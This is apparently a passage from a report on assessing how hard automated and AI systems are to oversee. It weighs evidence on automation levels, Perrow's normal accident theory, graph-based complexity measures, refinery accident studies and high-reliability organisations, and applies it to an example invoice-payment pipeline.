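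They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It ranges from +1, when both rankings put every pair of conditions in the same order, to −1, when they put every pair in the opposite order. In an experiment comparing low, medium and high automation, tau is 1 if performance improves significantly at each step. It is about 0.82 if performance is better with high automation than with the other two, which are tied. The overall figures are averages across experiments.

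| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Results as automation increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | Better in 12, no trend in 3, worse in 1 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −.337 | Worse in 5, little or no trend in 3, better in 1 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −.242 | Lower in 6, no trend in 4, higher in 2 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | Lower in 5, no trend in 4, higher in 2 |

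All four averages have the sign that the lumberjack effect predicts. The evidence is strongest for the benefit in routine work. The loss after a breakdown is statistically significant (p = .031), but it comes from only nine experiments. The loss of situation awareness is just under the usual threshold of .05 (p = .049). The evidence for a fall in workload is weaker than the published p of .056 would indicate, because the test statistic printed beside it (−1.284 for 12 experiments) corresponds to a p of about .11.

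These figures do not show how much worse people became. A delay of one second and a delay of one minute count the same if both are statistically significant, and a real difference that a small experiment failed to detect counts as a tie. A reader cannot use a tau of −.337 to calculate how many more errors will go undetected at level 7 than at level 5.

The harm seemed greatest when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that compared the two kinds of system, the researchers calculated a tau of .68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a breakdown. They concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if taking back manual control is a serious concern.

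This advice is plausible, but the −.90 rests on very little evidence, because the meta-analysis lists a result for performance after a breakdown for only two of the six experiments, with taus of −.816 and −1. The researchers also looked for the boundary after seeing the data, so new experiments would need to confirm it. Even if the boundary is real, it doesn't separate the two example systems. The coding agent chooses its own edits, and the payment drafter chooses the payment before the approver sees it. The approver can refuse the payment but has no part in choosing it, and so misses the involvement that would help them keep the situation in mind.

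The experiments still bear directly on the claim that autonomy adds nothing once an assessor knows a system's complexity. Researchers gave people the same task with different amounts of automation, and on average the people with more automation coped worse when it broke down. If the system's complexity stayed the same, this is evidence that autonomy matters in its own right. But the meta-analysis did not rate complexity, and a machine that does more may also have more hidden workings, so complexity may have increased along with automation.

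The results also cover only part of oversight. In the breakdown tests, the automation stopped completely and people had to resume the work by hand. An invoice pipeline with a wrong account number keeps running and never returns the work to a person. The situation awareness measure is more relevant to that case because it included failures to notice wrong advice from the automation, but it combined these with questionnaires and other tests.

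### A test in a nuclear simulator

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students who had learned an artificial task for the study. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four experiments used anyone else, and one of those used military personnel working outside their expertise. Of the four, only a study of air traffic controllers measured performance after a breakdown. It found no significant effect, although the controllers did slightly worse with the automated aid.

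Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with eight licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant. The crews used a computerised procedure system, which guides operators through the steps of a task. Each crew used it at four degrees of automation, from manual to highly automated.

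In each scenario, the crew first tested the plant's pressure relief system, which involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The procedure system could not continue because the plant was not in the required state, and the crew was supposed to close a separate block valve. The simulator then produced another disturbance, followed by an automatic reactor shutdown. Both events brought the relief system back into use, so a crew that had not dealt with the stuck valve risked a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant.

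Jamieson and Skraaning found that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction. They found no effect on workload and no loss of performance in handling the failure. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 with five objections. The most important is that the fault was in the plant, and the procedure system neither broke down nor gave wrong advice. An aid that helps people manage faults may well help more if it does more, so the absence of harm here is weak evidence of what happens when the aid itself is wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that automation in real plants often has trouble because of the equipment and sensors it depends on, and they later drew up a taxonomy of automation failures to support this. Even one of their sharpest critics accepted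 that the stuck valve was a realistic kind of failure. But it did not test whether crews notice bad advice, so the objection stands for anyone who wants to know whether an approver will catch an agent's mistake.

Wickens and colleagues also doubted the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various process parameters were, and the researchers compared their answers with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. Another critic added that by the end of a scenario, operators may have worked out what they had not understood at the time. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that nobody has a well-validated measure for this kind of work, that stopping a realistic scenario to ask questions disrupts it, and that the meta-analysis itself accepted indirect measures. These are good reasons for their choice,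 but the ratings still measure whether operators knew which parameters mattered, not whether they knew what was happening. The reported rise in situation awareness is therefore weak evidence that automation kept the crews better informed.

The crews' opinions fit the lumberjack effect better than their performance did. As automation increased, operators reported more difficulty with being out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues object that Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports too little weight. Jamieson and Skraaning suggest that operators may just have disliked the system because it was unfamiliar. That is possible, but experienced operators may also sense a risk that a few scenarios are unlikely to reveal.

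With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of performance. Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They reanalysed the data with two more scenarios from the same series of experiments and again found no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). They put the statistical power of this analysis at 0.94, a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. This answers much of the objection, but the analysis could still have missed a smaller effect, which may matter in a nuclear plant. A later commentator recommended Bayesian statistics for such disputes because, unlike an ordinary non-significant result, they can measure how strongly data support the absence of an effect.

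The last of the five objections is that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the predicted trade-off between that and performance after a failure. It could still test whether more automation makes failures harder to handle, which matters more for oversight. An earlier experiment in a French nuclear simulator, which Jamieson and Skraaning describe in their 2018 presentation, measured both kinds of performance. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on performance after a failure. The participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures, so the experiment is not strong evidence for either side.

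Critics later also objected that every scenario contained a stuck relief valve. After the first one, crews had reason to expect another, whereas automation is supposed to be most dangerous when a failure surprises people. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the crews did not simply learn the answer, because some never found the block valve solution and others found it late or failed to apply it again. The task had therefore not become trivially easy, but repeated failures may still have kept the crews more watchful than in a plant that runs without trouble for months.

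### Simple tasks and complex work

In simple tasks, the degree of autonomy predicts how people perform after automation fails, though the evidence shows the direction of the effect better than its size. The lumberjack effect has not been established in complex work. The meta-analysis contains almost no data on how experts in realistic settings handle a failure of their automation, and the little it has shows no clear loss of performance. But the nuclear experiment doesn't refute the effect, because its crews never had to deal with faulty advice.

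The two sides also disagree about what would count against the effect. Jamieson and Skraaning read it as a universal prediction, which a few well-run experiments can discredit by not finding the effect. Its defenders read it as a claim that more automation makes a failure of human performance more likely, and that competing tasks, training and clear displays can strengthen or weaken this tendency. The second reading is more reasonable, but it makes the autonomy rating less useful on its own. If the effect of moving from level 5 to level 7 depends heavily on those other conditions, an assessor has to know them to predict much from the rating.

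Complexity may be one of those conditions. Jamieson and Skraaning share Perrow's view that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and they doubt that results from one carry over to the other. If they are right, the effect of autonomy would depend on how complex the system is, so the two are not just rival predictors. The existing studies cannot show this, because the nuclear crews differed from the students in training, experience and teamwork as well as in the complexity of what they controlled. Any of these differences could explain why more automation did the crews no visible harm. A better experiment would give one group of trained people one task and vary the number of hidden links and the degree of automation separately.

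Until someone runs such an experiment, an assessor can treat a high autonomy rating as a warning where one person may suddenly have to take back a well-defined task. The existing experiments don't similarly support treating a low rating as reassurance. The invoice pipeline is rated 5 because a person approves each payment, but none of these experiments tested whether an approver notices an error that has already spread to the records used to check the payment.

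## Rating complexity and coupling, and what the rating predicts

An error can change both a payment and the records that an approver later checks it against. Autonomy scales leave out this kind of link between parts of a system. Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which he developed from the accident at Three Mile Island, rates a system by such links and by how fast trouble spreads along them.

### Three Mile Island

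On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island plant stopped. According to *Three Mile Island and Bhopal*, the equipment worked as designed for the first few seconds. The reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. But the valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, because it showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. Meanwhile, backup pumps were running to no effect because someone had left the valves on their pipes closed after maintenance.

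In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures if it had occurred by itself.

Most of the instrument readings were correct, but they led the operators to address the wrong problem. High-pressure pumps had started automatically to replace the lost water. Readings from the pressuriser, a tank that regulates pressure in the cooling system, were rising. The operators feared that it would fill completely, which they had learned to prevent, so they cut back the pumps. But pressure in the core was falling, and the core needed more water. Over half of it melted, and the rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

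Two pressure gauges also gave conflicting readings. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, use these readings as a warning about AI systems that explain their own faults. They think a system is easier to fix if it reports only that something has gone wrong than if it gives a misleading reason.

The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, blamed the operators for not following procedure. Perrow's book, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), instead says, "The system caused the accident, not the operators." His *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) argues that operators can choose the right procedure only if they know which kind of accident they are in. The manufacturer's training department had said that operators learned not to cut back the pumps during a leak, but these operators did not know they had a leak.

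Perrow also calls such accidents unanticipated, but this is harder to accept because there were two close warnings before Three Mile Island. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there cut back the pumps too. The plant was running at about 9% capacity, and they found the fault before it damaged the core. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority also described the whole sequence, including the operators' mistake, in a report that reached the nuclear regulator that November and the manufacturer the following April. Two months before the accident, the manufacturer replied that it had already considered these matters.

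He argues that such warnings stand out only afterwards. Power companies sent the regulator about 2,000 reports a year of events that might affect safety, and it had no good way to analyse them. This explains why nobody acted on the warnings, but at least one person was still able to work out the interaction in advance. That is encouraging for anyone assessing an AI system, who can trace its links on paper without the time pressure of an emergency.

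Perrow noticed that the plants were only loosely connected, so the lesson from Ohio did not reach Pennsylvania. Links can carry warnings as well as errors, so removing them can block both. If the fraud scorer in the invoice pipeline could not read the supplier records, a false account number in them could not affect its scores, but it also could not detect that a supplier's account number had changed twice in a week.

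### The chart and the claim of inevitability

Perrow charts systems on two dimensions. Interactions between parts range from linear (expected and easy to follow) to complex, and coupling ranges from loose to tight.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, trade schools | Universities |

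When part of a dam gives way, its operators understand the failure but may be unable to stop it. A university has many surprising interactions, but it has time to find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Operators of a nuclear plant may neither understand a failure nor have time to stop it, so Perrow expects system accidents mainly in systems like this, which are both complex and tightly coupled.

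A system's position on the chart can also change. According to *Accidents, Normal*, air traffic control became less tightly coupled once rules on separation and narrow routes kept aircraft further out of one another's way. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) rated the AI of the time as complex but loosely coupled, because few systems joined models together. They predicted that coupling would tighten as developers connected more models.

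Perrow argues that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. He starts from the premise that equipment, designs, procedures and operators all fail sometimes. Engineers add alarms and backups for the failures they expect, but two or more small failures can combine in a way nobody expected and defeat these safeguards. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it.

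Most combinations of failed parts are harmless, but engineers cannot test every combination in a large system to find the harmful ones. A system with eight parts has 28 possible pairs of failed parts and 70 possible groups of four. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and about 41 billion groups of four.

An accident can be "inevitable" in this sense and still be very rare. Suppose a type of plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a system accident each year. Over 30 years, a single plant has about a 3% chance of having one, but a group of 100 such plants has about a 95% chance of at least one. The owner of one plant and the government of a country with 100 could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same theory.

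This also makes the claim that accidents are inevitable almost impossible to refute because, as *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out, even a long record without accidents does not rule out a future one. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* objects that the theory is "unnecessarily pessimistic" about what engineers can do. An assessor needs only the weaker claim that complex, tightly coupled systems are harder to oversee than others, and researchers can test that.

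Perrow also doubted that reorganising the people in charge would solve the problem. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because someone who can see the whole system must respond to a failure immediately, but complex systems need local control, because only people close to the work can make sense of small, odd failures. In the accounts department, the manager can stop all payments at once, but a clerk who has dealt with a supplier for years is more likely to notice that its account number looks wrong. *Normal Accidents* offers no clear way to have both kinds of control without an expensive redesign.

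### Counting links

Perrow rates systems by a list of traits. Complex systems have, among other things, many common-mode connections, feedback loops, controls that affect one another, and indirect information about what is happening inside. Tightly coupled systems allow no delays, have only one workable order of steps, and have little slack in supplies or staff. An assessor can use the list to find problems, but two assessors may disagree about how many feedback loops count as "many".

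An engineer at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health tried to replace some of these judgements with numbers. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, draws a system as a graph, with a point for each part and an arrow wherever one part depends on another. The main measure is **cyclomatic complexity**, which comes from software engineering:

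V = E − N + 2

where E is the number of links and N the number of parts. In a graph with one start and one end, V is the number of independent paths between them, meaning paths that are not just combinations of the others. An unbroken chain always has a V of 1, and every extra link between existing parts raises it by 1. Sammarco also counts the links going into each part, its **in-degree**, and those coming out, its **out-degree**. A part with a high out-degree may be a common-mode connection, because its errors can reach many others directly. A part with a high in-degree has many influences on it, so people may find its behaviour hard to explain.

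In the company's diagram, the invoice pipeline has eight parts and seven links, so V = 7 − 8 + 2 = 1. Suppose the supplier-record updater changes records that the supplier matcher, the order checker and the fraud scorer all read. This adds three links, so V = 10 − 8 + 2 = 4.

| Part | Links in, plain chain | Links in, shared records | Links out, plain chain | Links out, shared records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
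| Mail reader | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Extractor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Supplier matcher | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Order checker | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fraud scorer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Supplier-record updater | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Payment drafter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Payment sender | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The payment sender is the end of the process, so it has no links out in either version. 

The updater's out-degree rises from 1 to 4, which makes it the obvious place to look for trouble. All three new links run backwards, creating feedback loops through which one invoice can affect the next. Yet no part has become more autonomous. Each step does the same job as before, a person still approves every payment, and the pipeline keeps its level 5 rating.

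These numbers depend on what the assessor draws. If the supplier records count as a ninth part, V is still 4 (11 links and nine parts), but the updater's out-degree falls to 2 and the records have an out-degree of 3. If the assessor instead adds the language model that the steps share, with a link to each of the eight steps, V rises to 11. Two careful assessors could therefore report 4 and 11 for the same pipeline. Comparing two systems means little unless the assessor uses the same rule for what counts as a part in both.

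V also treats all extra links alike, whether they are harmless shortcuts or dangerous loops. *A Normal Accident Theory-Based Complexity Assessment Methodology for Safety-Related Embedded Computer Systems* (Sammarco, 2003), the dissertation behind the later article, partly fixes this. It compares two graphs that each have two outputs and a V of 4, then calculates V separately for the parts behind each output and adds the results. The total is 6 for the graph whose outputs share parts and 2 for the other, so the adjusted measure detects common-mode connections that plain V misses.

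Neither version accounts for what happens inside a part, so a low V is reassuring only if people can understand each part. Bianchi and colleagues note that early translation software worked in separate steps, with checks between them that could catch errors, whereas a modern system may do everything in one neural network. If that network is drawn as a single part, its V is 1, but an overseer cannot check for errors until the translation comes out.

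### Measuring coupling

Counting links also doesn't measure how fast errors travel. A simple measure of coupling is the time between a change in one part and the first hard-to-undo action that relies on it. In the invoice pipeline, that is the time between a change to an account number and the first payment to the new account. If the company makes every new account number wait a day before any other step can use it, the diagram doesn't change and V is still 4, but the staff have an extra day to notice a mistake.

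Bianchi and colleagues suggest that a language model connected to a self-driving car should show a screen asking the user to confirm each operation. This is a different kind of slack, and it would loosen the coupling between the model and the car's controls. But it would also lower the system's autonomy, because the user has to approve each operation. If drivers then caught more errors, either the looser coupling or the lower autonomy could explain the result. The one-day wait is a better test because it adds slack without giving anyone a new decision to make.

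### An experiment with office lights

Sammarco tested the graph measures on a simulated controller for the lights in an office. The controller adjusted one lamp near the window and one near the wall according to daylight, the user's settings and whether anyone was in the room. The experiment used three scenarios, each with a simpler and a more complex version of the controller. All 32 volunteers tried all six versions, half in one order and half in another, and rated each from 1 to 5 on how predictable, observable and usable it was. Observers who did not know the purpose of the study also took notes, which made up 30% of each score.

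The analysis covers 28 people. Sammarco excluded the other four because they gave almost everything top marks while the observers' notes indicated much lower ratings. The table gives the median scores.

| Scenario | Predictability, complex / simple | Observability, complex / simple | Usability, complex / simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light in an empty office | 2.42 / 4.38 | 3.79 / 4.38 | 3.75 / 4.67 |
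| Choice of lamps | 2.50 / 4.67 | 3.99 / 4.60 | 4.00 / 4.50 |
| Push buttons | 2.64 / 4.95 | 4.14 / 5.00 | 4.04 / 4.25 |

The simpler version scored significantly higher on all three qualities (p < .001). The gap was by far the largest for predictability. People felt they could see fairly well what the complex controller was doing, but not what it would do next.

Five of the 15 graph measures had correlations with the ratings above Sammarco's threshold of .25. The strongest, at .54, was a form of cyclomatic complexity calculated around the most critical part of the system. The other four, which included in-degree and out-degree, had correlations between .27 and .32. This is weak evidence for choosing those five over the rest, because there were only six versions of the controller. Many of the 15 measures must have risen and fallen together across those versions, and adding more volunteers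 would not separate them.

Autonomy stayed constant in only some of the scenarios. In the lamp-choice scenario, a user could ask for more light than the chosen lamp could give. The complex version then made up the difference with the lamp the user had not selected, while the simple version left that lamp off. The complex version was therefore also more autonomous.

The other two scenarios had no such clear difference in autonomy. In the empty office, the simple version turned on a dim light after five minutes, as the user had set it to do, while the complex version waited until someone came back. In the push-button scenario, pressing the button of a half-lit lamp turned it off in the simple version and raised it to full brightness in the complex one. The gap in predictability was 1.96 and 2.31 points in these two scenarios, and 2.17 in the one where autonomy also differed, so extra autonomy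 is unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores.

Familiarity is a more serious rival explanation. Sammarco deliberately made the simple versions behave the way most people expect lights to. A lamp that gets brighter when someone tries to switch it off would surprise people however few links its controller had. A stricter experiment would keep the visible behaviour the same during normal use, change only the hidden links, and then introduce a fault.

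The experiment also recorded people's impressions, not whether they caught errors. The ratings are relevant because predictability and observability are close to the knowledge and observation that overseers need. But impressions can be badly wrong. In the programming study, most people who failed to deal with a silent defect were confident in their solution. The volunteers were also mostly technical staff aged 45 to 65, and Sammarco warns that nobody knows whether the same measures would work for other systems.

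Drawing the graph may have been more useful than the scores. While applying the method, Sammarco found a hazard in the controller's original specification. If the daylight sensor failed, the controller was supposed to keep using the last good reading. This is a sensible rule, but if the sensor failed on a bright afternoon, the controller would still be using that afternoon's reading after sunset and would leave the lamps off for anyone who walked in.

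In an early trial, a display also confused some users because it could show 100 watts while the lamp was off. It showed the dimmer setting, but a separate signal determined whether the lamp had power. The relief valve light at Three Mile Island had the same flaw of showing a command instead of a result.

### Releases and fires at oil refineries

Most evidence about actual accidents comes from Frederick Wolf's studies of American oil refineries. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) reports that the theory had been tested very few times since 1984.

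Sammarco describes the earliest of Wolf's studies, a dissertation on 36 refineries that operated from 1992 to 1997. Wolf needed a way to rank them by complexity, so he counted the states that each refinery could be in. Pipes and processing units meet at control points, where operators monitor quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. The index multiplies together the number of possible states of every quantity:

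C = Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Qₘ

where each Q is the number of states that one quantity can have and m is the number of quantities. A small plant with three control points, each monitoring three quantities that can be low, normal or high, has 3⁹ or 19,683 possible states. A fourth control point would raise this to 531,441. Wolf rated coupling by the type of process. Continuous processes counted as tightly coupled because their steps have a fixed order and little slack, while batch processes counted as looser.

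Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material and more fires and explosions. This supports Perrow's theory with evidence of real harm, not just impressions. But the index counts every quantity, even one that affects no other. Ten thermometers in ten sheds would raise it as much as ten on a single pipe, so it partly measures size, and a large refinery has more equipment that can leak or catch fire. Sammarco mentions no adjustment for size in summarizing the study. Wolf also did not rate the refineries' autonomy, so the study cannot show which of the two ratings predicts accidents better.

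Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, then looked at 70 refineries over 1993–97 and found that hazardous releases were also related to resources (p = .01), with more releases at refineries that had fewer resources. Wolf interprets this to mean that tight coupling can come from budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process, since a plant with less money has less slack.

A companion study of the same refineries, *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, controlled for complexity and coupling and reported the same relationship with releases. Resources were also related to worker injury rates, but capital spending on health, environment and safety had no significant relationship with either outcome. General slack, such as enough staff and time for repairs, may protect a refinery more than safety projects do. Refineries with recent accidents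 may also spend more on safety, which could hide a real benefit of that spending.

An assessor cannot determine an AI system's coupling from a diagram alone. If the accounts department halves its approver's hours, the review load ratio doubles and each payment gets half as much attention, even though the pipeline's links and autonomy level stay the same.

### Hopkins's objections

Andrew Hopkins, a critic of the theory, would probably object to counting a shortage of money as tight coupling, since that would let the theory's supporters claim credit for the ordinary observation that poorly funded plants have more accidents. In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), he argues similarly that attempts to add organisational interests and power to the theory replace it instead of expanding it.

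His more basic objections are that the theory's concepts are ill-defined and that it covers only a very small category of accidents. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster shows the first problem. Bianchi and colleagues describe the accident as unfolding very much as Perrow had outlined, but Perrow himself, in *Accidents, Normal*, says it was not truly a system accident, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. If informed readers disagree about such a famous case, a record of "system accidents" will depend heavily on who compiled it.

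The invoice pipeline raises the same difficulty. One wrong digit spreads through the records and misleads the approver. If the extractor's mistake is the only failure, this is a component failure with far-reaching effects. If letting the updater change bank details without approval counts as a second failure, in the design, the case looks like a system accident.

Graph measures resolve part of this objection, because two assessors who agree on the parts and links will calculate the same V. But Sammarco covered only three of Perrow's 13 traits, all related to complexity and none to coupling. Much of the judgement also lies in identifying the parts and links, as the values of 4 and 11 for the same pipeline show. To test cheaply whether trained assessors would draw similar graphs of the same AI system, researchers could give several of them the same documents and compare the results.

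The objection that system accidents are a small category matters less for oversight. *Accidents, Normal* accepts that component failures cause far more accidents than unexpected interactions do, and classes neither the Bhopal gas leak nor the Exxon Valdez oil spill as a system accident. But a person overseeing an AI system has to catch both kinds of error. Hidden links can make a single error hard to notice, and a lack of slack can make it impossible to stop in time, whether or not the result counts as a system accident.

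Hopkins also argues that the theory has very limited relevance to policy. This is a fair criticism of its best-known advice, to abandon or completely redesign the most dangerous systems, because few organisations will do either. The link counts lead to more modest changes. In the invoice pipeline, the company could remove the updater's permission to change bank details, or hold each change until a clerk has telephoned the supplier. It could then plant a few wrong account numbers and see whether staff catch more of them than before.

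## Whether good organisation can offset complexity

If two companies ran the same invoice pipeline and planted the same wrong account numbers in it, one company's staff might catch far more of them than the other's. Perrow doubted that reorganising people could make a complex, tightly coupled system safe. In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations whose records seemed to contradict him. If the researchers were right, an assessor who rates only a system's links and autonomy overlooks how the organisation running the system affects the difficulty of overseeing it.

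### The aircraft carriers

According to Bourrier's *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (2011), the project's researchers began with US air traffic control, the electricity operations of a Californian power company, and peacetime flying on two US Navy aircraft carriers. They later added the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) describe the carriers, which they considered the most extreme of the original cases. Aircraft take off and land at short intervals on one moving runway, while crews nearby refuel others whose engines are running. Many of the sailors are young and new to the work, and almost the entire crew changes every 40 months.

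An aircraft carrier has a strict formal chain of command, but crews worked differently during flight operations. Officers from different units planned the next day's flights mostly by arguing until they agreed. On deck, even the lowest-ranking sailor who saw a danger had a duty to halt flying without first asking a superior. A sailor who was wrong might face criticism but no penalty, and one who was right often received public praise. The carriers kept their hierarchy but let anyone on the spot stop the work, which came close to the mix of central and local control that Perrow thought so hard to achieve.

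The crews also checked one another constantly. An aircraft lands by catching a cable, and the crew has to set each of four braking engines for the aircraft's speed and weight. Too heavy a setting can pull the hook off the aircraft, and too light a setting can let it roll into the sea. Separate teams set the engines by hand in different compartments, people at two other stations repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people listen in for anything unusual. By April 1987, crews on the USS Enterprise had handled 250,000 landings, which required about a million settings, and there was no record of losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting.

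If nothing has gone wrong in n independent trials, an assessor can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. The four settings for one landing are not independent, because they all rely on someone identifying the aircraft correctly, so n is 250,000 and the limit is about 12 losses per million landings. Few AI systems have a record as impressive as this. A company that has sent 3,000 payments without a known loss can rule out only rates above 1 in 1,000, and only if it would have noticed a misdirected payment.

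The carriers' record also leaves out most near misses. Rochlin and colleagues found that lessons from past mistakes spread through written procedures and through stories experienced sailors carried from ship to ship. But nobody documented a wrong setting that someone corrected in time, because it was not a reportable incident. A crew that made ten wrong settings and a crew that made ten thousand would have the same clean record if they corrected them all. People overseeing AI agents should therefore log the errors they catch, because a rise in caught errors can warn them before one gets through.

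### The challenge to Perrow

The group called these high-reliability organisations. Weick and other researchers attributed their good records to habits that *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, lists as a preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, attention to front-line operations, commitment to resilience, and deference to experience. *High reliability organizations* points out that an assessor could score an organisation on such habits before anything goes wrong. The challenge to Perrow is that if some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with few accidents, then accidents in such systems are not inevitable in any sense that matters to the people running them.

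The Berkeley group chose its cases because they already had good safety records. Studying only safe organisations has the same weakness as studying only accidents, because unsafe organisations may have the same habits. Bourrier replies that the group never meant to draw a representative sample. That is a fair defence of the fieldwork, but it doesn't show that the habits caused the safety. Perrow also accused the researchers of getting too close to the people they studied.

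Long-term figures don't isolate the effect of organisation either. The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. But the Navy also adopted angled decks and better landing aids over that period, and the totals aren't adjusted for how much it flew. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other hazardous activities.

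More useful evidence comes from cases where the technology stayed much the same and the organisation changed. Rochlin and colleagues followed an aircraft carrier after the Navy had cut two weeks from its pre-deployment training to save money. The crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment. Bourrier studied four nuclear plants and found that workers often departed from formal procedures at some and rarely at others, depending on how the plant had organised the work. Neither study measured how many errors people caught, but both make it plausible that the same system can be harder to oversee in one organisation than in another.

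### Sagan and the bear at Duluth

In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the optimistic view that good organisation can offset complexity. He chose the American nuclear forces, which had strict discipline and had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. If their safety came from good organisation, there should have been few occasions when chance prevented a disaster. Sagan searched declassified documents for such occasions and found many.

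Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021) retells one of them, based partly on an interview with Sagan. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the US Air Force spread 161 interceptor aircraft across the northern United States. The aircraft could carry nuclear missiles meant to destroy whole squadrons of Soviet bombers. Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at the air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence, shot at it and raised the alarm, which alerted other bases to possible saboteurs.

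Most of the bases received the correct warning. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, and the klaxon signalled a Soviet attack. Pilots ran to their nuclear-armed aircraft and started the engines. The figure on the fence had been a bear, and when the base commander telephoned Duluth, he learned that there was no attack. He drove onto the runway with lights flashing to stop the aircraft. According to War History Online's *The Time A Black Bear Nearly Set Off A Nuclear War*, Volk Field was so small that it had no control tower, and the Air Force had rushed it into service for the crisis.

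The bear and the wiring mistake would each have done little harm alone. They combined because a safety measure, the shared alarm, linked the two bases, and the need to launch quickly left only minutes to find the mistake. Sagan acknowledges that other steps would have had to follow take-off before a nuclear war, but each weapon would have been under a single pilot's control.

A supporter of the Berkeley group could say that the organisation worked, because an officer with the authority to check did so in time. Leveson and colleagues accept that people can read Sagan's near misses either as luck or as proof of good defences. One way to decide is to find out how often commanders in that position telephoned first. The call was a defence if procedure required it and commanders reliably made it, but luck if this commander merely happened to be doubtful. Likewise, when an approver in the accounts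 department catches a false account number by ringing the supplier, an assessor should count the call as a safeguard only if approvers make it routinely.

Sagan's explanation applies even if the military is careful. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, he argues that large organisations rely on routines because nobody can think every decision through, that their members look for trouble mainly where experience and training direct them, and that units within them pursue their own interests. In the closing lines of his 1993 book, reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he also concedes to the optimists that the nuclear forces did better than anyone should reasonably have expected, though worse than people knew. Good organisation may therefore greatly reduce the danger without eliminating it.

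### How complex the organisations' systems were

Dulac and colleagues, who are safety engineers, answer this challenge by arguing that the safe organisations did not run complex, tightly coupled systems at all. Their main example is air traffic control. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors and each flight into phases, linked only by a few controlled steps, such as handing an aircraft from one controller to the next. They also reserved separate airspace for different kinds of flight. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. The gap is often five miles, which an aircraft flying at 300 miles an hour takes a minute to cover. In peacetime, carrier crews could delay or divert a landing when conditions were bad.

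On this account, the good records support Perrow's choice of variables, because the organisations were safe partly because they were loosely coupled. The records also undermine his pessimism, because engineers chose the loose coupling and could choose it elsewhere. Loose coupling does slow work down. Spacing aircraft further apart means landing fewer of them each hour, and a company that holds every new bank account number for a day will make some payments late.

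This argument becomes circular if critics call every safe system loosely coupled, because then no safe system can count against the theory. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled some systems were partly by how often they had accidents. The account of air traffic control avoids the problem because anyone can check the sectors and spacing without knowing the accident record.

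Two of the Berkeley cases fit the engineers' argument less well. Rochlin and colleagues wrote that carrier operations were so complex that nobody could know the content and order of every task. Diablo Canyon is a nuclear plant, which Perrow would call both complex and tightly coupled, and Dulac and colleagues do not discuss it. But a single plant is weak evidence, because by the 3/n rule, 30 years without a serious accident would exclude only accident rates above about one every ten years.

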